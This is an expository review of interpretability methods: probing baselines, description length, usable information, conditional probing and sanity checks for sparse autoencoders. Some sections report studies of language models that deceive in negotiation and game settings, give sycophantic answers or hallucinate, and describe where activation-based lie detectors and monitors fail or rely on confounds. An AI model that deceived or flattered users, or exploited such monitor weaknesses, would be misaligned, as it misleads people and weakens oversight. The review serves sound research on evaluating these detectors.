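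On the word layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, because a word completely determines its random label but does not always determine its part of speech. Voita and Titov call this result wrong, though it is not really a mistake. The probe needed a much longer code for the random labels, which shows that they were much harder to learn. When the variational method removed unneeded units from the probes, the hidden layers kept 33 to 75 units for real labels and 137 to 481 for random ones.

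Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The accuracy ranking of the two contextual layers changed with the random seed, but the code was consistently shorter for the first layer. Selectivity, by contrast, ranked the second layer higher. Comparing code lengths relative to the control would also rank the second layer higher, because the gap between the code for the control task and the code for the real task is larger there.

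Code length also has a weakness. As Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, its ranking of representations can depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose one representation is a copy of the label with 5% errors. A probe that uses it needs 0.286 bits per label from the start and never improves. Another representation contains the raw data, from which a probe uses 1 bit per label for the first 100 labels while it works out the exact rule, and no bits after that. With 200 labels, the codes are 57 and 100 bits, so the noisy copy ranks higher. With 1,000 labels, they are 286 and 100 bits, so the raw data ranks higher. Whitney and colleagues also found such reversals with real data.

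They suggest choosing an acceptable loss first and then measuring what it takes to reach it. The surplus description length counts only the bits above that loss. If 0.286 bits is acceptable in the earlier example, representation A has a surplus of 100 × 0.714 ≈ 71 bits and B has a surplus of 900 × 0.714 ≈ 643 bits, however many labels come afterwards. A simpler measure is the number of labels needed to reach that loss, which is 100 for A and 900 for B. Both measures require someone to decide what loss is good enough.

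### Accuracy against complexity

Description length combines accuracy and effort into one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) keep them separate in *Pareto Probing*. Three of them had also worked on the argument for powerful probes, but they still held that relying on accuracy alone ends up measuring the sentence rather than its representation. They showed that relying on simplicity alone gives equally absurd results. If only the simplest probes count, the best representation for tagging is often a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single one that marks the word. This code contains no grammar, but a simple probe can use little more than a word's identity, which a one-hot code makes as easy as possible to read.

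One approach is to train many probes of different complexity and plot their accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a frontier, and the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how accurately probes can decode a representation across the whole range of complexity.

For linear probes, one of their measures of complexity is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix *W*, which describes roughly how strongly the probe uses how many directions. They train each probe to minimise

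$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(y_i \mid r_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$$

and vary *λ* to get simpler or more complex probes. For multilayer probes, they shuffle the training labels and measure how many of them the probe can memorise.

On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText representations did better than BERT at every level of the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, because looking up each word in a dictionary made from the training data already gets 72% to 87% of the tags right. They got a more believable result with full dependency parsing, which covers all the dependency edges in a sentence. In English, BERT had a hypervolume of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but it scored slightly below fastText in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27).

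A frontier shows the trade-off between accuracy and complexity without fixing an exchange rate between them. It still depends on how researchers measure complexity, which its proponents call a very open problem. They make the same criticism of description length, since anyone can "hack" the agreed distribution *α* to give a favoured kind of probe a short code. The choice of training algorithm has a similar effect in the online code.

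### Information that a decoder can use

The third proposal puts the decoder into the definition of information. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start with a predictive family *V*, a set of functions that an observer can use to make predictions. It might contain all linear classifiers, for example. The remaining uncertainty for this observer is the lowest loss that any member of the family can achieve:

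$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big]$$

The usable information, or *V*-information, is the improvement over the best prediction from the same family without the representation:

$$I_V(R \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid R)$$

*V*-information equals ordinary mutual information when *V* contains every possible function, and *R²* multiplied by the variance of *Y* when *V* contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise. The definition therefore covers both powerful and simple probes as special cases.

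Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through calculation. Suppose an activation contains two independent numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is "yes" when they differ. The two numbers determine the label, so the mutual information is one bit. But the usable information for a linear classifier is zero. Its loss cannot fall below one bit, because each number alone is uninformative and no weighted sum separates the cases where they differ from the cases where they match. If the next layer calculates a third number that is 1 when the first two differ, the usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

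Xu and colleagues use the example of decryption, which makes a message usable without adding information to it. Similarly, a network adds no information to a sentence but can make existing information usable by a simpler decoder. This resolves the puzzle created by the data-processing inequality. Mao and colleagues apply the same idea to training, which can leave a model's mutual information with the right answers unchanged while making more of it usable.

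Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate from samples with many dimensions. For a restricted family, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically halves when the number of samples quadruples.

The definition does not count the examples needed to find the best function in the family, so two representations with the same usable information could still have very different description lengths, like A and B above. It also does not show whether the network or the decoder did the calculation, so the doubt about the letter-counting probes remains.

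### Choosing the decoder family

These measures all still require choosing a decoder, but they make the choice explicit. A linear family of decoders assumes that the relevant information lies along straight directions. This can be false. *Pareto Probing* cites evidence that BERT often represents a word's position in the sentence along a spiral. A low linear score for position would then reflect the shape of the representation and would not show that BERT had lost information about word order.

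The right family of probes depends on who or what is supposed to use the information. For privacy, it should include anything an attacker could run. An attacker with the weights and all the activations could run SIPIT, which recovers the full prompt. An engineer who wants a monitor that uses little compute can justify using only linear probes. Neuroscientists often justify the same choice by comparing a linear probe to a single downstream neuron.

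A claim about what the network can easily use is harder to justify, because the probe should then resemble the layers that follow. Near the output, a linear probe is a reasonable stand-in, since a language model turns its final activation into scores for the next word with little more than one linear map. In the middle of the network, many nonlinear layers still follow, so a linear probe may be much weaker than they are, while a large multilayer probe may learn functions they never compute. Choosing a suitable family of probes requires knowledge of the particular network, which a high probe score does not provide.

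Researchers can at least check whether their conclusion depends on the choice of probe. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well decoders could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in image-recognition networks. They started with a linear decoder and added hidden units in steps. For layers that compress their input, larger decoders kept recovering more, so no single score could be taken as the true amount of information preserved. But the researchers mainly wanted to know whether trained layers preserved more than random ones, and on that question the linear and largest decoders gave matching results in 18 of 20 comparisons.

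## What should a probe's accuracy be compared with?

The random networks that Spiridonov and colleagues used are only one possible baseline, and each baseline tests a different explanation for a probe's success.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports several baselines for a task in which a probe had to use a language model's activations to identify which of ten emotions a written description expressed.

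| Method | Explanation it tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Luck | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | A leak or other error in the procedure | 10.6% |
| Classifier on word counts | Telltale words in the text | 54.6% |
| Probe on token embeddings | Token identity, without context | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | | 63.6% |

The word-count classifier uses TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection of texts. Without using any activations, it beats guessing by 44.6 points, which is 83% of the probe's 53.6-point advantage over guessing. Only the remaining nine points require an explanation beyond the words themselves.

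The emotions were equally common, so guessing scored 10%. When one label is more common than the others, the minimum baseline is the accuracy of always giving that label. The decoder that always answered "outdoor" scored 80% this way.

Shuffled labels can test the probing procedure, but they are a weak test of anything else. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to check probes on models that answer questions about images. One probe counted the objects in a picture with 96.6% accuracy from BLIP-2's image encoder, although the full model's written answers were right only 25% of the time, which is chance for four options. A probe is almost guaranteed to score low on labels shuffled image by image, so a low score cannot show whether the encoder made the objects easy to count or whether a probe could have counted them just as well from the raw pixels. A probe on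 the pixels, or on an untrained encoder, would test that.

### Probes on untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed both trained and untrained LSTM encoders. LSTMs are networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a running state. They trained some encoders on language modelling, translation and other tasks, and left others with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. Then they trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict each word's part of speech and its "supertag", one of 1,327 labels that describe in detail how a word combines with its neighbours.

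They also used a stronger version of the majority baseline, which gives each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data. The table compares this baseline with the best context-sensitive layer of an untrained encoder and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Task | Probe training data | Most common tag per word | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder | Gap between encoders |
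|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 3.1 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 |

With all the data, the untrained encoder beat the word baseline on supertags by 13.8 points, which is 64% of the trained encoder's 21.5-point improvement. Comparing the trained encoder only with that baseline would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of its training. With 1% of the data, the untrained encoder was no better than the word baseline on supertags and clearly worse on parts of speech.

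Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probes were identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To check, they trained probes to predict a word a few places away from the current one, out of about 1,000 candidates. Probes on the untrained encoders did this more accurately than probes on any trained encoder. The trained encoders' better tagging results therefore cannot come from a better record of the neighbouring words.

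The untrained networks also weaken the common argument that a layer is better for a task because training put the relevant information there. Researchers had found that the first layer of a translation model was better than the second for tagging parts of speech, but the untrained encoder had the same pattern, with an accuracy of 93.8% on the first layer and 90.3% on the second.

How much data to train the probe on depends on the claim. Training on the full dataset tests whether a well-trained probe can extract the information, and in that setting the untrained network is a strong baseline. Training on a small dataset tests how easily a probe can learn to extract the information, which description length also measures.

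### Why random weights preserve the input

Random weights scramble a sentence, but scrambling is different from erasing. Suppose each word has a random vector of length 1 with 500 numbers, and the network's state after reading three words is

$$h = a + 0.5\,Mb + 0.25\,M^2c$$

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the vectors of the current word, the word before it, and the word before that. *M* is a random rotation that the network applies at every step, and the state shrinks by half each time.

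To find the previous word, a decoder can rotate every word in the vocabulary by *M* and take the dot product of each result with *h*. The right word scores about 0.5. Wrong words score about zero, give or take 0.05, because two random directions in 500 dimensions are almost perpendicular. The highest score among 1,000 wrong words is only about 0.17. The word two places back scores about 0.25, so the decoder can usually identify it too, but the one before that scores 0.125, which is too low to distinguish it from the highest-scoring wrong words.

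A linear probe can learn such dot products, although nobody designed the network to store words this way. It needs many examples because it has to learn about each word separately. Real LSTMs are nonlinear, but Zhang and Bowman note that reservoir computing, which trains only the readout of a fixed random network, relies on the same effect.

Training can damage this record because it adapts the weights to a task that an exact list of nearby words may not help with. This could explain why the trained encoders were worse at identifying neighbouring words. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights also preserve their input.

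### What does the representation add?

Researchers usually subtract a baseline's score from the probe's score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this can hide information that the baseline lacks.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 words have their usual part of speech and ten are exceptions, such as "walk" used as a noun. A baseline that uses only the word's identity gets 90 right. A representation contains the correct tag for the ten exceptions and nothing about the other 90 words. The probe gets the ten exceptions right and guesses "noun" for the rest, which is correct 30 times, so its accuracy is 40%. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy gives −50 points, even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

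Conditional probing gives the second probe both sources. If *B* is the baseline and *R* the representation, the measure is

$$\text{Perf}([B; R]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The brackets mean the probe receives the two lists of numbers joined end to end. In the second term, zeros replace the representation so that both probes have inputs of the same size. In the example, the combined probe scores 100% and the baseline 90%, which gives +10 points.

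When performance is the negative of the probe's loss, this estimates how much usable information the representation adds for probes in the chosen family *V*:

$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, R)$$

Hewitt and colleagues note that Pimentel and colleagues define information gain in a way that is conditional in theory, but calculate it by subtraction. This allowed BERT to have a negative gain over fastText in Basque. A probe with access to both could have avoided this by ignoring BERT.

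Conditional probing also helps answer a question Hewitt and Liang had reopened: which ELMo layer has more information about parts of speech. With ELMo's context-free word layer as the baseline, plain subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer is still ahead, but about half its lead under subtraction came from information the word layer already had.

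These differences are close to the smallest the method can reliably detect. In theory, the conditional measure cannot be lower than plain subtraction, because the probe can always ignore an extra input. But for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional measure was 0.17 bits and plain subtraction gave 0.18.

The change was more noticeable in RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers. With subtraction, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information already available from the word layer faded, while the rest persisted much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same trends.

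The result still depends on what the baseline *B* includes. An untrained LSTM would probably score well above zero in this test, because its activations contain information about neighbouring words that a context-free word vector lacks. To measure what training added, researchers would need to include the untrained network's activations in *B*.

### Holding out whole groups

A random split between training and test data can let a probe use a different shortcut. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The probes were accurate on names that weren't in their training data. But if Paris is in the training set and Lyon is in the test set, a probe can do well by detecting that Lyon is in France and predicting a typical French location.

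Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also held out whole groups, such as every place in one country. The probes did considerably worse, though still better than chance. They tended to put a held-out country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the models represent location, while the probes had memorised part of the conversion into latitude and longitude.

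More recently, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) applied the same test to deception in *The Point of No Return*, and also compared activations with text. Without telling them to deceive, they put four language models in five situations where the models could gain by lying, including a card game, a used-car sale and a salary negotiation. To find where a model's written reasoning turned towards deception, they stopped it after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations, and measured the share that ended deceptively. A "commitment juncture" is a sentence that raises this share by more than 30 percentage points.

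They trained classifiers to detect these sentences in four situations and tested them on the fifth. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The text column gives the score of the better of two word-count classifiers, one that uses the latest sentence and one that uses all the reasoning so far.

| Model | Text only | Final-layer activations | Difference |
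|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.482 | 0.645 | 0.163 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.491 | 0.705 | 0.214 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.544 | 0.714 | 0.170 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.111 |

The activations clearly contain something that carries over between situations and that word counts miss. But word counts are a poor substitute for reading the text, because vocabulary learned from card games and mazes is of little use for detecting a lie about a car's brakes, even if a reader could spot it.

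Human readers did much better. Merrill and Srivastava showed people extracts from reasoning that ended in deception. The majority predicted deception in 26% of cases when the extract stopped just before the commitment sentence, and in 79% when it included that sentence. So the text often reveals the decision, and a language model that read it might match the activation probe. The experiment shows that activations beat word counts, but not that they reveal something a reader couldn't find in the text.

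Holding out a group helps only if the shortcut fails in that group. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case where two targets, the model's answer and the truth, coincide. If a model always gives the answer its instructions prescribe, and that answer depends only on the truth, a probe for one target is also a probe for the other. More test examples of the same kind cannot separate them, so the test set has to include cases where the two disagree.

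*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found signs of this problem in published probes, many of which seem to have relied on whether the model was complying with its prompt. One probe was nearly perfect on Gemma 4 in three tests designed to separate truth from such confounders. But in another test, which used a persona that contradicts the facts, its AUROC was 0.171, meaning it ranked true and false answers in the wrong order about 83% of the time.

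### Probing for contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data, and the model's score then partly measures memory. Some researchers have tried to detect contamination with a probe that separates suspect texts from texts the model cannot have trained on. But the two sets usually differ in other ways. WikiMIA, a popular test set, contains Wikipedia passages about events before a model's training cutoff and passages about later events, so a classifier can separate them by topic without using the model.

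*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires two controls. One repeats the whole analysis with random labels to catch errors such as information leaking between training and test data. The other is the strongest classifier that can be built from textual differences between the two sets. It uses averaged token embeddings, short character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and an independent language model's probabilities for the text.

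On WikiMIA, this text-only classifier was right about 86% of the time, so a probe's success there is almost no evidence of memory. On two matched sets from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a public corpus, the classifier scored between 49% and 52%, as it should when the sets differ only in whether the model trained on them.

Braun also limits the probe to activations from before the answer to a question appears, because later activations could indicate whether the model assigns the answer a high probability. A probe given those later activations could separate easy questions from hard ones and mislabel the difference as contamination.

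The obvious next step is to subtract the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's, but Braun found that this fails badly. In simulations without any contamination, a test based on the largest difference across layers should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time. The actual rate depended on how many features the text classifier had:

| Text features | Accuracy of text classifier | False alarms |
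|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

A classifier with more features has to estimate more weights from the same examples, which makes it less accurate on new data. The probe then seems to detect something extra, even though it and the classifier are detecting the same difference between the texts. The strongest classifier is therefore the one that is most accurate on new data, which may not be the one with the most features.

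The number of labels used to train the baseline also matters. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.836 when trained on 500 labels and 0.904 when trained on all of them. A probe transferred without any target labels reached 0.952, which is a lead of 0.116 over the first classifier but only 0.048 over the second.

Braun solves this by testing how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. The test multiplies each layer's accuracy by a weight and adds the results. The weights sum to zero, so any baseline common to all layers cancels. With three layers at 60%, 65% and 70% and weights of −1, 0 and 1, the result is 10 points whether the baseline text classifier scores 50% or 58%.

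But surface differences can themselves become easier or harder to read in deeper layers. To correct for this, Braun splits the uncontaminated texts into two halves that differ about as much on the surface as the original sets do. Probing these halves gives a placebo profile, and the test statistic is

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\left(A_\ell - A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\right)$$

where *A* is the probe's accuracy at layer *ℓ* and *w* is the weight. In one simulation, where surface differences became much easier to read with depth, this reduced false alarms from 72% to 5%.

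The best real test used versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had added benchmark questions to the training data, either 7 or 50 times each. They had chosen the questions at random, so the remaining ones made an ideal comparison, and the text-only classifier scored 51% to 52%. Only one of four tests was significant (*p* = 0.0075), and it was for questions repeated 7 times. Neither test at 50 repetitions was significant, although more repetition should have produced a stronger effect.

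The problem was the placebo, whose estimate changed with the random split. This variation was 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as the variation the significance test had allowed for, and *p* rose to 0.0745 once Braun included it. The method has therefore not detected contamination in any model, including one that saw each question 50 times. It may be too insensitive, or a linear probe may have nothing to find before the answer appears. Earlier results on activation probes are consistent with either explanation. Braun reports that a probe by Liu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models with questions deliberately added once or twice.

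### When the probe only ties with the text

When a probe and a simple baseline score about the same, the test may be too easy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined probes for hallucinations, or confident false statements, on HaluEval, a benchmark whose prompts contain both a correct and a false answer. Measuring word overlap with the correct answer gave an AUROC of 0.98, while their probe had 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers instead, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62.

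Ties are harder to interpret when the text classifier has no access to the correct answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) probed for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For Gemma, word counts in the responses gave AUROCs of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, and the activation probes were only 0.01 to 0.03 better. For Llama they were 0.03 to 0.08 better. These gaps show only that word counts miss something. The study concludes that the activations must contain at least a little structure that is "not recoverable from text alone", which goes too far, because the model computed those activations from text and anyone with the model can recover them by running it again.

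Even if a probe only ties with a text classifier, its accuracy shows that the activations contain the information and that this kind of probe can extract it. The tie gives no reason to think that the network computed anything about sycophancy beyond encoding the words, though it may have. When both scores are near the maximum, a tie is also weak evidence that the network did nothing more. On Gemma's factual questions, for example, even a perfect probe could have beaten the text classifier by only 0.03.

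For someone who just wants a working detector, a tie between a probe and a word-based classifier on one dataset is a reason to test both on another. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared its probe with the best of several word-based classifiers. After training on synthetic conversations, that classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

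Two detectors with equal scores may also make different mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time but they never fail on the same example, at least one of them is always right. A conditional probe can reveal this, whereas subtracting one score from the other gives zero. Similarly, in the high-stakes study, many combinations of a probe and a language model that read and classified the conversations did better than either method alone.

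## Do sparse autoencoders find a network's features or impose their own?

A probe can test only for a property that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of unlabelled activations, and researchers then work out what each direction stands for by examining the texts or images that activate it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that many researchers hoped to list all of a model's features this way, perhaps completely enough to check that the model would never lie.

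A sparse autoencoder's dictionary of directions is useful only if the directions come from the network rather than from the method. This is hard to check, because the autoencoder produces a dictionary no matter what activations it is trained on, and nobody has a list of the network's true features to compare it with.

### The dictionary and its assumptions

The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a direction *dⱼ* of length 1 and adds up the results to get a reconstruction:

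$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The function *f* sets some of the coefficients to zero. In the standard version, training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|\Big]$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, while the penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. The usual measure of accuracy is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

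A dictionary usually has many more entries than an activation has numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 73,728 entries on a Gemma model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. In their main comparisons, about 160 entries were active at a time.

The design of a sparse autoencoder assumes that the network represents each feature as a direction, that an activation is the sum of the active features, and that few features are active at once. These assumptions come from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

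Even when all three assumptions are true, the loss can be lower for the wrong dictionary. Suppose a network represents "French" as (1, 0) and "about animals" as (0, 1), so a French text about animals produces (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions reconstructs it with two coefficients of 1, at a penalty of 2. Adding an entry along (1, 1) lets the dictionary reconstruct it with one coefficient of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41. If such texts are common and the dictionary has entries to spare, training will favour a separate entry for "French text about animals", although the network has no such feature.

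### How the sparsity rule limits the search

There are several versions of *f*. ReLU sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU also sets positive values to zero if they are below a learned threshold. TopK keeps the *k* largest values for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so the number of active entries can vary between inputs.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each rule restricts what an entry can detect. With ReLU or JumpReLU, an entry is active for every activation on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network represents three concepts along one direction, at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Any entry that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or 3, so no entry can detect the middle concept alone. TopK allows more flexible boundaries because its entries compete, but it separates activations by angle, so it cannot separate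 these three concepts either. It also uses the same number of entries for every input, although a concept that varies in many ways needs more entries than a simple one.

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed these limits on artificial data. ReLU and JumpReLU entries detected a concept perfectly when a straight line could separate it from the others. When no line could, their F1 score (which combines precision and recall) never exceeded 0.5. In another test, five groups of points varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a group's variance only when *k* exceeded the group's number of dimensions. Their alternative, SpaDE, activates entries close to the input and did well on both tests.

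These datasets violate the assumptions of existing methods by design, so the results do not show how often real networks violate them. But there are known cases. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent.

### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders can recover features when the assumptions hold. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder with 3,200 entries and about 20 active at a time, which matched the data exactly. A feature counted as recovered if some entry had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

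When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests dictionaries of several sizes inside one another, also recovered almost none. These three methods still explained about 67% of the variance. Because TopK succeeded, the data must have contained enough information to find the features, so the failures came from the other methods.

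In a more realistic version, some features were far more frequent than others. All four methods explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. They recovered almost only the most frequent ones.

These percentages look different if features count in proportion to how often they occur. The frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3% of activations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale that covers 4.3 powers of ten. The most frequent share *q* of the features therefore accounts for about

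$$\frac{1 - 10^{-4.3q}}{1 - 10^{-4.3}}$$

of all occurrences. If the methods recovered exactly the most frequent features, the 7–9% would account for 50–59% of occurrences, and TopK's 43% for almost 99%. A dictionary like this could describe much of what a network usually does. It would be a poor way to check for rare behaviour, because the rare features are the ones it lacks.

Other scores can also fail to reward true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audits the widely used benchmark SAEBench and recommends against two of its metrics. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that one of these metrics ranked a dictionary of true features, with exactly the right coefficients, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

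### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with three partly random baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and only its thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

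They used three tests besides explained variance. To test interpretability, they had a language model describe an entry based on the texts that activated it most. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the entry, where guessing would score 0.5. For sparse probing, they chose the single entry that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, and trained a probe on it. For causal editing, they tried to change only one fact about a subject. For example, they moved coefficients from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

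These are the scores for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of the Gemma model, using the better way of drawing random directions for each baseline:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

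Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained dictionaries, citing baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores, because the probing score came from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. It is unclear from the abstract which baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, but the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 in the detailed results.

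The word "match" is also too strong. Across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, trained dictionaries did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in sparse probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also reports that trained dictionaries reconstructed an image network's activations better than dictionaries with random decoders, and with fewer active entries.

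The causal-editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5 (0 on the first part and 1 on the second). The trained dictionary scored 0.220 above that level and the frozen decoder only 0.054 above it, about a quarter as much. Shi and colleagues point out that both trained and baseline scores were close to 0.5 at the other two layers, so only layer 12 gives an informative comparison.

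### How much can a nearly frozen direction learn?

The soft-frozen decoder came closest to full training, but it was not very frozen. A direction at the limit of the constraint has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *r* is the random start and *u* is any direction perpendicular to it. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the learned part can make up 36% of the squared length.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions. That rules out an entry with a cosine of 1 with the feature, but an entry can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature. This is about 30 times the cosine between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which is typically about 0.02. Several entries can also learn the same *u*. When they are active together, their random parts partly cancel, and the sum of ten equally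 active entries would have a cosine of about 0.92 with *u*.

Tighter limits show how much this freedom mattered:

| Minimum cosine with random start | Squared length free to learn | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
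| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Causal editing worked nearly as well when only 10% of each entry's squared length could change during training, so it does not require entries that closely match the network's features. But it worked much worse when the entries were completely fixed, so the learned directions mattered for editing even when they were only a small part of each entry.

Sparse probing barely depended on the decoder, which makes sense because it uses only the coefficients, and the encoder that produces them could learn freely in every row of the table. Interpretability scores also depend only on when an entry is active, so the frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for both tests. It still scored 0.638 in sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5, and about 30% of its entries had an interpretability above 0.7. Among 73,728 random entries, one will often separate a concept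 reasonably well by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders. Their evidence against those evaluations is strong for sparse probing and interpretability and weaker for causal editing.

### Tests that separate trained from random dictionaries

A more demanding editing test had already distinguished trained dictionaries from frozen ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer, "Mary", depends on the two names and their order, and earlier work had identified the parts of the network that process them.

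Makelov and colleagues paired each sentence with another that differed in one respect, such as the order of the names. They added or removed a few dictionary entries to bring the first sentence's activation as close as possible to the second's. Then they checked whether this edit led the network to the same prediction as replacing the whole activation. The limit on the number of entries is essential because even random directions can turn one activation into another if the edit uses enough of them.

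With dictionaries trained on this kind of sentence, editing two to six entries could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that should come next. Dictionaries with frozen decoders did much worse, but about as well as dictionaries trained on general web text, which often needed 32 or more edits to have a noticeable effect. Researchers normally use dictionaries trained on general text, so the test shows that learned directions can give better control, but not that they usually do. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their dictionaries thoroughly, and better-tuned ones might perform better.

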